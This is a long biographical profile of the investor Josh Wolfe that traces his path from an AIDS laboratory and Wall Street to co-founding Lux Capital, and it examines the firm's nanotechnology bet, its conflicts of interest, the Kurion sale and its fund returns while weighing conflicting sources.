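# Josh Wolfe: his career from Wall Street to Lux Capital

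## Who is Josh Wolfe, and what did he do before Lux Capital?

Josh Wolfe is an American investor who co-founded Lux Capital, a New York venture capital firm, in 2000 and still helps lead it. Venture capital firms raise money from outside investors and buy stakes in young private companies. Lux specialises in deep tech, meaning companies based on new science or engineering, such as biotechnology, robotics or space hardware. Wolfe was born in 1977 or 1978, judging by the ages in press profiles, and grew up in Coney Island, Brooklyn. Before Lux, he worked in an AIDS laboratory and at three Wall Street firms.

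Reporters and officials turn to Wolfe partly because of what his firm owns. Lux Capital's web page *Josh Wolfe* lists investments including the defence company Anduril, the video-generation company Runway and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It puts the firm's assets under management (the total value it manages for investors) at $7 billion. Wolfe also often speaks in public. In July 2023 he testified at a House hearing on American leadership in emerging technologies, and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Chairman Gallagher's Opening Remarks, Witness Testimony* (2023) lists him first of three witnesses.

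Most published information about Wolfe's early life comes from Wolfe himself. The main exception is a 2001 trade-press profile, whose reporter also interviewed the scientist who had mentored him as a teenager.

### How a venture capital firm works

A venture firm invests mostly money from its limited partners, typically university endowments, foundations and wealthy families. Most of Lux's limited partners are now endowments or other nonprofit institutions, according to Celarier (2022) in *The Renaissance Man of Venture Capital*, a profile for *Institutional Investor*. Limited partners commit money to a fund, a pool that the firm invests over some years and then pays back with any gains, and they generally cannot withdraw it for about a decade. Wolfe regards this as his great advantage over hedge funds, whose investors may be free to leave every year, quarter or even month, which keeps the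 managers focused on the short term.

A seed investment is the first, or nearly the first, outside money a company takes. Wolfe compares it to a poker ante. The firm puts in a little money and sets technical milestones that will show whether the founder's idea is real. If the company meets them, the firm can put in more. Lux invested $1 million of seed money in Variant Bio, a genetics company, in 2018 and another $15 million in 2020. The firm usually gets its money out only when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange.

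Most of a fund's gain comes from very few companies. Wolfe explained this to the radio host Ritholtz (2019), in *Transcript*, using the example of a $500 million fund with about 25 companies. If the fund owns 10 per cent of a company that sells for $5 billion, that sale returns the entire $500 million. The next five companies together might return it a second time and the remaining 15 or 20 a third, tripling the fund. He also offered a cruder model, in which a third of the companies lose everything, a third return roughly what was invested and a third return ten times as much. With equal investments, that comes to about 3.7 times the money, slightly more than the threefold return he gave but within the three to four times he says a successful fund aims for.

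(Tripling money in ten years is less spectacular than it sounds. If all of it went in on the first day and came back on the last, it would have grown by about 12 per cent a year. In practice a fund calls for the money in stages and pays it back as companies sell, so the yearly rate comes out higher.)

The partners earn money in two ways. The fund pays the firm an annual management fee, usually around 2 per cent of the money committed, which covers salaries and rent whether or not the investments do well. The partners also keep a share of the profit, usually about 20 per cent, called carried interest. Leaving fees aside, a $500 million fund that tripled would make $1 billion in profit, and the partners would divide $200 million of it. Firms negotiate their own terms, but the structure is much the same everywhere, so a venture investor can get rich from one good company despite many failures.

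### Coney Island and the AIDS laboratory

Wolfe calls this business "the perfect hybrid" of science and capital markets, and he came to it from the science side. He is the only child of divorced parents. His mother, a public school teacher who also tutored, raised him in a two-bedroom apartment they shared with his grandparents. One grandparent drove a truck at night delivering the *Daily News*, and the other was a retired meter maid. He says that growing up without money made him want it, and that the hustlers on the Coney Island boardwalk taught him to look for the angle in any pitch. When a founder presents to Lux, he first wonders, aloud or to himself, whether he is looking at a fraud.

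This story is perhaps too neat, and Wolfe seems to know it. In the same conversation with Ritholtz, he attributed his whole career to "randomness and optionality" and acknowledged that it only looks orderly in hindsight.

Wolfe's laboratory work was about how AIDS affects children. He did it at the State University of New York's health science campus in Brooklyn, where Dominic Auci was his mentor. In *For Nano Venture Capitalist, 'Money and Science Make Sense'*, a profile for the nanotechnology publication *Small Times* (Henderson, 2001), Auci recalled that Wolfe came to him in 1995, as a high school senior, and asked to work with AIDS patients. Auci did not want a schoolboy there. "We were taking our lives in our hands," he said. Wolfe kept asking until Auci gave in.

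The research was meant to last six months, from the end of the school year into the summer. It ran over, so Wolfe kept coming in after school and at weekends, and then for much of his free time during his first three years of college. Cornell is some 200 miles from Brooklyn, so he presumably came in during vacations in those years; he told Ritholtz that he spent summers on research.

Wolfe co-authored papers from this work in *Cell Vision* and the *Journal of Leukocyte Biology* (leukocytes are white blood cells). The research was in immunopathology, the study of how disease and the immune system damage each other and the body. Later biographies tend to exaggerate his role a little. TIGER 21's *Josh Wolfe*, a biography from a membership network for wealthy investors, says he "conducted and published cutting-edge" research in leading journals, and Lux now describes him as a published scientist.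 He is one, but he did the work as a student in someone else's laboratory, and co-authorship doesn't show how much he contributed. The best evidence of his contribution comes from Auci, who said he was impressed that Wolfe assembled many of his own concepts from "bits and pieces" of what the laboratory was doing.

Auci's date for Wolfe's AIDS research is the better one because it fits his own recollection, in an interview with the newsletter Praying for Exits, in *Conversations*, that he was in the laboratory in "the mid 1990s". Celarier's profile says he was 13 when he decided to look for a cure for AIDS, which would have been around 1991, four years before Auci's date. But her sentence is about the decision, and he may well have made it some years before he began laboratory work.

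Sources differ on Wolfe's Westinghouse award. The Westinghouse Science Talent Search was a national research contest for high school seniors, which took Intel's name in the 1998–99 school year. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology's *Westinghouse (Intel) Science Talent Search*, a list of the school's successful entrants, separates the 300 semifinalists from the 40 winners. Celarier and the podcast biography in Voices of Impact's *Advantage, Access, and Achievement* both call Wolfe a semifinalist. Henderson says he received a Westinghouse "scholarship" that paid for his time in Auci's laboratory.

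The contest judged research that students had already done, while the scholarship in Henderson's article paid for research that Wolfe was about to do. There may have been two awards, or Henderson may have conflated them. "Semifinalist" is the safer description because it claims less and Wolfe didn't dispute it when Praying for Exits put it to him. Society for Science, the contest's organiser, has a separate book of semifinalists alongside the finalists in its *Westinghouse Science Talent Search 1995*. If Wolfe entered as a senior in 1995, his name should be in that book.

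Wolfe had planned to earn both a medical degree and a doctorate. He says he changed his mind because Auci traded futures and options while the centrifuge was spinning. A futures contract commits two parties to a sale at a fixed price on a later date, and an option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a fixed price. Both let a trader make or lose a lot of money quickly on a small outlay. Wolfe has told the story for more than twenty years, and only the sums have varied. Celarier's version gives "thousands of dollars", and the newsletter's gives thousands or tens of thousands. Wolfe's memory is the only source for those figures. Auci's remarks to Henderson don't mention the trades, but they are consistent with Wolfe's story. Auci was studying for an MBA at the time, thought that whatever came out of the laboratory should have "marketable applications", and encouraged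 Wolfe towards business because he "had bigger fish to fry".

Wolfe started reading the *Wall Street Journal* and books by and about speculators. With two high school friends, he took a summer job at a brokerage in Rockefeller Center, calling strangers from the telephone directory to ask for their accounts. The boss had them write down what they would be worth in ten years, and Wolfe remembers that his number was the biggest in the room. His next summer jobs were in marketing for a juice distributor and in a warehouse for test-preparation packets, and he found them "simply terrible".

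### Cornell and three Wall Street firms

Wolfe entered Cornell as a biology major and graduated in 1999 with a Bachelor of Science in economics and finance. Ritholtz introduced him on air as something like a molecular biologist out of Cornell, and Wolfe did not correct him, though his degree was not in biology. It is unclear exactly when he switched, but if Auci is right about the first three years of college, Wolfe was still going back to the laboratory when he was already far along in his move to finance.

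His biographies list Prudential Securities, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney as his Wall Street employers. TIGER 21's version and the Santa Fe Institute's *Josh Wolfe* (he is a trustee of the institute, a research centre in New Mexico) describe all three in almost the same words. Both probably come from one text that Wolfe or Lux supplied, so they count as a single source. Wolfe's own account in the newsletter is more modest than the three early banking jobs these biographies suggest.

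Wolfe worked first at Prudential, during an "urban semester" in New York City while he was still enrolled at Cornell. The biographies place him in municipal finance, which helps cities and states borrow by issuing bonds. Wolfe remembers working on the municipal bond trading desk, which buys and sells those bonds after they are issued. The difference hardly matters for a student placement of a few months.

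That summer he moved to Merrill Lynch to work on the desk for financial futures, options and government strategy. Such a desk deals in contracts whose value depends on interest rates and government bonds, and advises clients on how to trade them. His boss told him that he had been the most likable candidate, not the smartest. A friend who sat across from him was the daughter of a senior Merrill executive, and she invited him to her family's house in Greenwich, Connecticut. Wolfe, who had thought wealth meant owning a house in Brooklyn, told Celarier that the visit "lit something in me".

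Celarier calls the Merrill job an internship. Henderson, writing only two years after Wolfe left Cornell, puts it after graduation, and one would normally trust the earlier source. Here the internship is still more likely. Henderson disposes of the whole Wall Street period in half a sentence, whereas Wolfe remembers an order of events, with the urban semester leading straight into the Merrill summer. Auci's memory helps too: if Wolfe gave the laboratory his free time for three years of college, the first open summer was that of 1998, before his final year. (Had the urban semester fallen in his last spring at Cornell, the Merrill summer would be that of 1999, and both versions would be true after a fashion.)

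Of the three, only Salomon Smith Barney, Citigroup's investment banking business, looks like an ordinary full-time job. Wolfe didn't mention it when he told Praying for Exits about his early career. According to TIGER 21's biography, which gives the most detail, he worked in the investment banking group on a $4 billion hotel merger and on a company's defence against an unsolicited leveraged buyout, an uninvited attempt to buy it largely with borrowed money. The biography omits the companies' names, his title and his dates. Henderson confirms that Salomon came before Lux, and Celarier writes that Wolfe and Hébert were working at separate Wall Street firms when they began to think of leaving.

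Wolfe had less than a year there, since he graduated from Cornell in 1999 and the founders incorporated Lux in March 2000. A new graduate on a merger of that size joins a team of senior bankers and does much of its spreadsheet work. We can infer from the two deals what he saw up close, but little about what he was responsible for.

Henderson's term for Wolfe, "investment banker", is more accurate than "former analyst", which people sometimes call him, though he was a banker for only a matter of months. Investment banks give the title "analyst" to their most junior recruits, so he may well have held it at Salomon, but neither TIGER 21 nor the Santa Fe Institute gives him any title there. Most readers, however, will take "analyst" to mean someone in equity research, who studies companies and recommends their shares. The co-founder with a record in that work is Hébert, who began his career in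 the equity research group at Lehman Brothers, according to a biography on the nanotechnology site InterNano.

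## How did Lux Capital begin, and what part did nanotechnology play?

Wolfe and Peter Hébert incorporated Lux in March 2000, the month the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked. The index lost more than three-quarters of its value over the next two and a half years. Hébert joked to Celarier that the timing was like Joseph Kennedy getting a stock tip from the shoeshine boy, which in Wall Street legend is the moment to sell everything. Neither man had a track record, a rich family or much of a network. They decided to make Wolfe's interest in science the firm's advantage.

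Wolfe and Hébert had been friends since about 1994, judging by the 25 years Wolfe mentioned to Ritholtz in 2019. Wolfe expects the worst and Hébert the best. Wolfe thinks a firm full of people like himself would only look for frauds, while a firm full of Héberts would pay any price for growth.

### The founders and their first investor

Lux's first outside investor was Bill Conway, one of the three founders of the Carlyle Group, a large private equity firm (one that buys whole companies, usually with borrowed money). The parent of a college friend made the introduction. Wolfe and Hébert pitched, and Conway said "I hope you make a billion" and invested. Wolfe calls it the luckiest day of his life. He told Ritholtz that nothing in his internships, his jobs or his time at Cornell could have pointed to that meeting, which goes a little too far if a college friend's parent arranged it. (The friend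 may have been Hébert's, who went to Syracuse.)

Conway's account supports the story. He told Celarier that Wolfe needed a break at the time, and that Lux's taste for exotic ideas intrigued him. He invested in all ten funds that Lux had raised by January 2022, though it is unclear how much he put in at the start. Other early investors included the hedge fund managers Stanley Druckenmiller and Ken Griffin.

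Wolfe now describes Lux's original plan as contrarian. He says everyone else was looking at dot-coms and optical networking, while he expected the next wave to come from chemistry, physics and materials science, and from universities outside Boston and Silicon Valley. Lux's first investments only partly fit this account. According to *New VC Firm's Report Outlines Nano Challenges, Opportunities* (Henderson, 2001), the firm had about $50 million in August 2001 and had made several investments in artificial intelligence, information security and wireless technology, but none in nanotechnology. By then Wolfe had finished a nine-month study of nanotechnology, so he must have started it by late 2000. He was therefore studying the field before Lux invested in it, though perhaps not from the firm's start.

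Henderson called Wolfe one of five co-founders but named only four: Wolfe, Hébert, Rob Paull and Jim Sharpe. A common list today names three, omitting Sharpe. Celarier writes that Lux started with several more founders and that only Hébert and Wolfe remain. They are the only founders still running the firm, but Lux Capital's *Robert Paull* calls Paull "Co-Founder and Venture Partner", and Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* still listed him as an adviser in 2026.

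Five is the best figure for the original group, because Henderson interviewed Wolfe only seventeen months after the incorporation. It is unclear who the fifth member was, but it was almost certainly not Larry Bock, a biotechnology entrepreneur who later became a partner at Lux. UC San Diego Library's *Larry Bock* says he "also founded the firm", but the same biography places him at another venture firm, CW Group, from 1998 to April 2004.

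### Research in place of a track record

Venture firms depend heavily on reputation. Founders with a choice of investors prefer the firm that backed the last great success, so one success attracts the next good company. A new firm has no such success to point to, so Lux tried to become known for understanding a field before most investors did. It chose nanotechnology, engineering with structures measured in billionths of a metre. Quantum mechanics matters at that scale, and materials can behave differently. Some of the early products were mundane, such as the zinc oxide for suntan lotion that an Illinois company was already selling by the hundreds of tons.

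Lux released *The Nanotech Report* in August 2001. It ran to 269 pages and cost $4,750, and at first only the investment community could buy it. Wolfe, then 24, wrote most of it. It covered what laboratories were doing, which universities led the field and where institutions might invest, under the headings of materials, modelling, measurement and manipulation. It contained few predictions. To measure public attention, Wolfe searched 5,906 publications by computer and found that fewer than 200 articles had mentioned nanotechnology in 1995, compared with more than 1,800 in 2000.

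Wolfe modelled the book on *The Internet Report*, an early survey by Mary Meeker and Chris DePuy of Morgan Stanley that many people credited with putting the bank at the centre of the dot-com business. He told Henderson that he wanted Lux to become a "thought leader" in the same way, and that the credibility would bring partnerships in future investments. He said revenue was not the book's purpose, though a hundred copies would have brought in $475,000, about half of what a 2 per cent management fee on $50 million yields in a year.

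DePuy wrote praise for the book's cover and predicted that nanotechnology would "create an investment mania", which he apparently considered a good thing. Charles Musgrave, a Stanford scientist who had won the first Feynman Prize in nanotechnology, gave a more useful endorsement because he knew the science, although he was not a randomly chosen reviewer and had received an advance copy. He praised the book for tracking the laboratories while the field was changing quickly, and for analysing early trends without getting carried away by hype.

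Lux was early to nanotechnology, but more than 80 venture firms already had active investments in the field, by one financial adviser's count. Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a Silicon Valley firm with two funds of more than $600 million each, had put $750,000 into a nanotechnology company that March. Wolfe said he had identified about 14 targets and that a handful would get money within months.

The next big edition came out in June 2003 at more than 500 pages, and its publicity was much less restrained. Lux Capital (2003) announced it as the work of "the leading venture capital firm focused on nanotechnology". Paull, by then a managing partner, said the field represented "the greatest investment opportunity of the next decade". The announcement also repeated a forecast by the US National Science Foundation that nanotechnology would be a $1 trillion industry by 2015. Lux estimated that the industry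 would need 800,000 American workers, when 40,000 American scientists were able to work in the field.

### A newsletter, a trade group and a research company

Wolfe had already gone further than Paull. In a March 2002 article for *Forbes*, he wrote that the technology revolution was only starting and that nanotechnology was its next phase. "This will be bigger than the Internet and more far-reaching," he wrote, as quoted in *VC talks nanotech in Forbes Magazine*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. He expected nanotechnology to create vast new wealth, destroy much old wealth and disrupt nearly every business.

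That year he started a monthly newsletter, the *Forbes/Wolfe Nanotech Report*, for people who wanted to buy nanotechnology shares. It carried interviews with scientists, news of start-ups and a model portfolio of listed companies. Forbes published it jointly with Angstrom Publishing. Hébert's biography at InterNano lists Angstrom among the Lux Capital investments he managed, so Lux had a stake in the newsletter as well as in some of the companies it covered.

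Wolfe also had a part in the NanoBusiness Alliance, the field's trade group, though how large a part is uncertain. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech VC profiled in Red Herring*, which summarises a magazine profile from January 2002, says he "helped found" it. Small Times' *NanoBusiness Alliance leader steps down, AtomWorks chief takes over* (2004) credits Mark Modzelewski and Nathan Tinker, who set out to create the group in 2000, and quotes Wolfe only as an admirer of Modzelewski's work. Both accounts can be true if Wolfe was an early supporter. It is safer to name Modzelewski and Tinker as the founders, because Small Times was reporting on the alliance itself and described their work in some detail.

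By 2004 the alliance had more than 250 members, including General Electric and JP Morgan Chase, and Small Times credited it with a key role in passing a $3.7 billion package of federal nanotechnology legislation. Modzelewski left that May to become a managing director of Lux Research, which Lux Capital had just created. Wolfe described the move as a logical next step because the alliance had been a place to ask commercial questions about nanotechnology and Lux Research would sell the answers.

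Hébert was the first chief executive of Lux Research, and Paull was another co-founder. Customers paid for a subscription instead of commissioning single studies. Hébert thought companies would pay for early warning of new technologies that could hurt their sales. His example was a fabric treatment that let people wash their clothes less often. If it caught on, Procter & Gamble might sell less Tide, and the suppliers of the detergent's ingredients would suffer too. Lux Research's backers included Lux Capital and Gerson Lehrman Group, which connects investors with paid experts.

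According to InterNano's biography, Hébert led the spin-off in 2003, while Lux Capital's *Lux Research* gives 2004 as the founding year. Small Times called the company "newly formed" in May 2004. The most likely explanation is that work on the spin-off began in 2003 and the company opened for business the next year.

Lux Research soon had some standing of its own, and in April 2008 its president told a US Senate committee that discovery in nanotechnology had given way to commercialisation (Nordan, 2008, *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery*).

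Wolfe sat on the board of Lux Research. The private equity firm Bregal Sagemount bought the company in June 2017 without disclosing the price, so what Lux Capital made on the sale is unknown. By then Lux Research had offices in Boston, New York, Amsterdam, Singapore and Tokyo. The buyer's announcement listed applied materials, energy, food and health among the company's subjects and didn't mention nanotechnology. A later speaker biography of Wolfe at iConnections, which runs investor conferences, still lists him as a director of Lux Research, but that is probably left over from an older text.

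### The October 2005 newsletter

By the autumn of 2005, Wolfe was editing a newsletter about nanotechnology shares while managing a venture firm that owned nanotechnology companies. He was also an investor in, and a director of, a firm that sold research on them. These roles overlapped in the newsletter's October issue, where the main article was his review of a new exchange-traded fund, the PowerShares Lux Nanotech Portfolio. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades on a stock exchange like a single share. The PowerShares fund tracked the Lux Nanotech Index, a list of 26 companies chosen by a committee for Lux Research.

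Small and mid-sized companies built around nanotechnology made up three-quarters of the index by weight. The other quarter was large companies, such as 3M and General Electric, that were adding nanotechnology to existing products. Each company within a group had equal weight, so that General Electric would not outweigh the others because of its size.

Wolfe told his readers that he was biased as an investor in Lux Research and that he hoped the fund would succeed. Elsewhere in the issue he mentioned his seat on the board. He said he had played no part in choosing the companies, which was the job of Matthew Nordan of Lux Research and Mark Kimsey, formerly of Lehman Brothers.

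Then he criticised the fund. Its expenses, capped at 0.60 per cent a year, were five times those of the best-known fund tracking the S&P 500. He thought it might be the best choice for someone determined to own a whole basket of nanotechnology shares, but he recommended neither this fund nor any of its rivals. (One rival, launched at $10 a unit in March 2004, had already fallen to $8.33.)

It speaks well for Wolfe that he didn't give the fund a warm review. The company that supplies an index usually earns a fee that grows with the fund, so Lux Research probably stood to gain from every subscriber who bought in. But Wolfe also had a newsletter to sell. He told readers that the best route to long-term profit was the ten "buys" in the newsletter's own portfolio, and anyone who followed that advice would need to keep subscribing.

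His interests also overlapped in ways that a disclosure about Lux Research could not convey. Harris & Harris, a listed company that invested in nanotechnology start-ups, was in both the index and the newsletter's portfolio. It had also invested alongside Lux Capital in Nanosys, a California company that made materials from tiny inorganic structures. The October issue mentioned Nanosys twice, and both times Wolfe disclosed that Lux owned part of it. Attentive subscribers could see where he had invested, but they could not tell whether those investments had influenced his advice.

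InterNano's biography of Hébert gives the fund's size as $150 million. In December 2013 Invesco PowerShares (2013) announced that it would close four funds, including this one. ETF Trends' *Reminder* reported that the fund had $25.4 million left on its last day of trading, 18 February 2014. It was perhaps a little larger before the announcement, as some investors may have left afterwards. But at the original 0.60 per cent fee, $25.4 million brings in only about $150,000 a year, which explains why a manager would close the fund.

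### How the nanotechnology bet turned out

The closure shows that investors had lost interest in owning nanotechnology as a category. It is much weaker evidence about whether the technology worked. A fund can shrink because the shares it holds fall in price or because its investors sell, and its size at closing doesn't show which happened. The index also favoured specialists, so the fund would have missed most of the gains from nanotechnology if they went to large chipmakers and drug companies.

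Wolfe's claim about the internet is hard to test because he gave neither a date nor a measure. The trillion-dollar forecast had a date, but its size depended on what one counted. If a company adds a nanoscale coating to a product, the "industry" might include just the value of the coating or the price of the whole product, which can be many times higher. On any ordinary reading, Wolfe's claim has not come true. No nanotechnology business has grown close to the size of the large internet companies, and there is no sign of the upheaval he expected in nearly every business. Paull's version is easier to judge because he specified a decade. Invesco PowerShares announced the fund's closure ten and a half years after his prediction.

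Venture investors had doubts much earlier. They put $480 million into nanotechnology start-ups in 2005, up from about $410 million the year before, according to *Venture capital in nano rises* (2006). Yet Nordan, who had helped choose the companies for the index, said in the same article that it was "still too early to call" whether such investing would succeed. Lux Research's own survey, reported by Nanowerk (2010), found that the total reached nearly $1.4 billion in 2008 and then fell by 42 per cent to $792 million in 2009. The financial crisis must account for some of that fall, though investment in nanotechnology for healthcare and the life sciences rose that year.

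Nanosys is the best case for judging Lux's own investments. The company started in July 2001, with Larry Bock among its founders. Lux first invested in April 2003, in a $30 million round described in Semiconductor Digest's *Nanosys raises blockbuster $30M despite skeptical VC community* (2003). It did so alongside older and much richer venture firms, which suggests that its plan to win partners through research was working.

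Nanosys then tried to sell $100 million of shares to the public. People in the industry expected a "coming-out party" for nanotechnology, but the company withdrew the offering in August 2004 and blamed market conditions. Maestri's *Nanosys withdraws IPO* reported that the company had lost $25.8 million in its first three years. Nanosys went back to private investors and raised about $40 million. InformationWeek's *Nanosys Raises $40 Million After Pulling IPO* lists Lux among the existing shareholders who took part.

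Nanosys found a use for the technology in making quantum dots, tiny crystals that improve the colours of television screens. In September 2023 Shoei Chemical (2023), a Japanese materials company, announced that it had bought substantially all the assets of that business. The price is not public, and it is unclear whether Lux still owned its stake, which Wolfe was managing as late as 2011. If it did, it had held the stake for twenty years, about twice the normal life of a fund. Even a threefold gain over that time would be a return of less than 6 per cent a year.

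Lux had earlier chances to sell its stakes in other companies. Canon bought Molecular Imprints, which developed a method for stamping very fine patterns onto computer chips. Cerulean Pharmaceuticals, which enclosed cancer drugs in nanoparticles, listed its shares on Nasdaq. Lux's page on Paull lists both outcomes but not what the firm earned from either, and a listing does not guarantee a profit. The bet led to products and some exits, but its financial result is unknown.

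In January 2009, without waiting for the mania, Lux closed its second venture fund at $100 million. By May it had invested about a third of that in 12 companies, mostly in the life and physical sciences. Bigelow (2009) found in *Lux Capital's Larry Bock and Josh Wolfe Warm to Venture Deals* that the firm's interests by then extended well beyond nanotechnology.

Wolfe never disowned nanotechnology. When Waite (2011) asked him in *NanoBusiness Interview* about energy investments that used it, he cited Kurion, Lux's nuclear waste company, saying its chemistry worked at the nanoscale. He also listed "being early is the same thing as being wrong" among the main lessons of his career so far. By then he had dropped the reference to nanotechnology from his newsletter's title, renaming it the *Forbes/Wolfe Emerging Tech Report*.

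## What has Wolfe built and backed, and what posts does he hold now?

Kurion, the nuclear waste company, established Lux's reputation. Wolfe says he prefers to find and fund a founder, but starts a company himself when he sees a large problem that no founder seems to be working on. He asks what "sucks" about an industry, looks for science that might fix it and recruits people to run the business. Lux puts in the first money.

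### Kurion

Wolfe chose nuclear waste mostly by ruling out the alternatives, he told Wesoff (2016) in *Lux Capital's Josh Wolfe Scored a 43X Venture Return on Kurion's $400M*, an interview for the energy news site Greentech Media. Investors were funding hundreds of solar companies, all competing on cost per watt. He expected most to fail and did not think he could pick the winner. He rejected biofuels because people have moved over time to fuels with more energy per unit of material, and burning crops reverses that trend. That left nuclear power, but the uranium miners he met seemed to him to be hucksters, and small reactors needed more money and more time for regulatory approval than a venture fund has.

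The main problem with nuclear power was the waste. Wolfe read the US Department of Energy's budget and found that about a quarter of it, some $6 billion a year, went to cleanup, mostly of waste from Cold War bomb-making. He also liked that demand for cleanup did not depend on whether nuclear power did well. New reactors would make more waste, old ones would keep making it, and closed ones would have to be dismantled and cleaned up. This is a good argument that the market would last, but it gives less reason to think a start-up could win work from the big contractors that already had it.

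His team scouted about 30 technologies that Kurion could license or buy. Some came from elderly scientists at the national laboratories. Wolfe told them that their technology could die with them or live on at Kurion, and that they would then own "a tiny piece of it". The industry veterans he hired then rejected any that cost too much, had too small a market or would never work. They kept two methods to start with: separating radioactive isotopes from water, and vitrification, which locks waste into glass. Wolfe said the young nuclear engineers from MIT had all gone to hedge funds, and most of the veterans he hired were nearly 60.

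Sources differ on who founded Kurion. Veolia (2016), the French water and waste company that bought it, credited Wolfe's side with having "founded and funded" it in 2008. Fehrenbacher (2016), in *French Giant Veolia To Buy Nuclear Waste Cleanup Startup Kurion*, names John Raymont as the founder and says Lux worked closely with him to form the company. Wolfe probably had the idea and Raymont turned it into a business, since Hébert told Celarier that "no one came to him [Wolfe]" with it.

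In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Its owner, Tepco, had to keep cooling the reactors with water, which became radioactive. Kurion was the only start-up among the companies Tepco chose for the cleanup. Greentech Media's *Veolia Acquires Nuclear Waste Specialist Kurion for $350M* compares Kurion's system to a household water filter. The water ran through steel vessels filled with a material that trapped particular isotopes, and workers replaced each vessel when its material was full. Kurion said it had removed 70 per cent of the radioactivity from the waste water within months.

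The contract made Kurion profitable and paid for acquisitions, and by 2016 the company had more than 200 employees and about $100 million in annual sales. So the method worked, but with a large element of chance. Wolfe had gone in with American waste in mind, and a disaster in Japan made the company. (He can fairly reply that his argument about demand had included a catastrophe.)

### What Lux earned from the sale

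Veolia announced in February 2016 that it would buy Kurion for $350 million and completed the purchase at that price in April, according to Schneidmiller (2016) in *Kurion Acquisition Finalized, Veolia Says*. Fehrenbacher, however, cites a source close to the deal who put the price nearer $365 million. Wesoff gives about $400 million, and *Josh Wolfe*, an undated biography on the site of the investment research firm BCA Research, gives "nearly $400 million".

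Veolia's own figure of $350 million for its purchase of Kurion is the one to use, though the others may not be wrong. Veolia described the price as "cash free", which usually means it excludes the money in the company's bank accounts. The sellers either keep that money or are paid for it separately, so if Kurion had a lot of cash by then, they could have received well over $350 million.

By Fehrenbacher's account, Kurion raised just $5 million from investors, which would make the sale price 70 times the investment. Lux's own return depends on how much of that money it put in and how much of the company it owned at the sale. Two other firms, Firelake Capital and Acadia Woods, had put in part of the $5 million, and they took part of the proceeds, as did other shareholders such as the scientists, who had tiny stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lux put in $3 million and owned 30 per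 cent at the end. It would have received $105 million, or 35 times its money.

BCA Research's biography gives 34 times "Lux's total investment", while Wesoff reports 43 times its initial investment. The figures are compatible, since shares bought in a later round usually cost more and so earn a smaller multiple. The 34 is probably what Lux received divided by what it invested. The biography's careless wording implies instead that the $400 million was 34 times Lux's investment, but then Lux would have put in nearly $12 million, about twice what Greentech Media says the company raised from all investors. If Lux invested a few million dollars, as Celarier says, it got back something over $100 million. Its limited partners would have received somewhat less, after Lux's partners took their share of the profit.

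### Variant Bio and Osmo

Wolfe got the idea for Variant Bio from *X-Men*, in which a character wears a helmet that lets him spot mutants in a crowd. He reasoned that if one person in a billion has some extraordinary trait, seven or eight people alive must have it. He wondered whether the genes of people who can get by on two hours of sleep a night, or smoke without getting lung cancer, could lead to new drugs. He put a team together through his contacts, and the scientists Kaja Wasik and Stephane Castel co-founded the company in 2018.

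Variant's approach is more sensible than the helmet, because seven or eight people scattered across the world would be very hard to find and too few for a statistical comparison. The company studies whole populations with unusual traits that matter for health, and it has cited strong bones, low cholesterol and resistance to cholera as inspirations.

Lux initially put $16 million into Variant and recruited a chief executive from the Gates Foundation, then brought in much richer investors. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led a $105 million round in November 2021. *Lux's Josh Wolfe on launching Lux Labs and making science fiction reality* (Garfinkle, 2024) gives the latest published total, about $130 million. Lux still names Variant among its main companies. However, the money raised reflects investors' hopes rather than their returns, and it is unclear how close Variant is to a drug.

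Both origin stories were told in hindsight. Osmo, which digitises smell, is better evidence for Wolfe's method because Celarier's January 2022 profile recorded the idea first. Wolfe told her that a phone can record sights and sounds and should one day do the same for smells. He had discussed the idea on Twitter and heard pitches, but neither the entrepreneurs nor the science was ready. By the time Lux announced its eighth fund in *Lux 8 + Infinite Potential*, it had co-founded Osmo with Alex Wiltschko, a former Google Brain researcher.

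### How a fund makes three or four times its money

Kurion's multiple is the return on one company, but a fund's gains also have to cover its losses on failures. Wolfe gave Celarier a version of the arithmetic he had used with Ritholtz, in which one or two companies each return the entire fund and all the others together return it twice more. The fund therefore returns three times its money with one big winner, or four times with two.

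This gets harder as funds grow. Lux's newest fund is $1.5 billion, so tripling it takes $4.5 billion. If Lux owned 10 per cent of a company, that company would have to sell for $15 billion to return the fund once. A sale the size of Kurion's, $350 million, would return less than a quarter of the fund even if Lux owned the whole company.

Wolfe said that Lux had achieved this sort of performance, averaging between 30 and 40 per cent a year. Celarier's profile includes no accounts to check that figure against. Tripling money over a full decade works out at only about 12 per cent a year. To earn 30 to 40 per cent, the average dollar would have to triple or quadruple in roughly three to five years, which is possible if the best companies are sold early.

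Wolfe was also speaking near the end of an extraordinary boom. Over two years, 25 of Lux's companies had merged, been bought or listed their shares. Eleven of those deals were with special-purpose acquisition companies, which are listed shells created to merge with a private business. Venture firms' reported returns include the estimated value of unsold stakes, so a boom raises those returns before anyone has been paid. Lux later said it was investing through its third market downturn, and the average may have fallen since.

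The best outside support comes from Scott Wilson, who runs Washington University's endowment and called Lux's returns "phenomenal". The university had committed about $185 million to four Lux funds, so Wilson would have seen the real results. But he gave no number, and few people criticize a manager they chose themselves.

### From $1 billion to $7 billion

In August 2019 Lux raised $500 million for early-stage companies and $550 million for more mature ones (Marinova, 2019, *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion Across Two New Funds*). It managed $4 billion by January 2022, twice as much as two years earlier, and more than $5 billion when it closed its $1.15 billion eighth fund in 2023.

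Lux Capital's ninth fund, which closed in January 2026, is its largest. Lux gives the size as $1.5 billion in *Announcing Lux Ventures IX*, while its law firm, Sidley (2026), says it is more than $1.5 billion. Lux now has 44 people managing $7 billion.

Those totals measure the money investors have entrusted to Lux and the paper value of its holdings, not how well it has invested. Lux raised $2.65 billion for its eighth and ninth funds, which is most of the increase since January 2022. A 2 per cent management fee on the ninth fund would come to about $30 million a year.

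### Lux Labs and the science pledge

In 2024 Lux turned its habit of starting companies into a programme, Lux Labs, which helps scientists take ideas out of the laboratory by sorting out patent rights, forming the company and finding board members. Wolfe told Garfinkle that the process may begin with a thesis, a breakthrough or a particular scientist whom Lux persuades to leave and start a company. He thought it was a good time to do something different because venture investors were pulling back.

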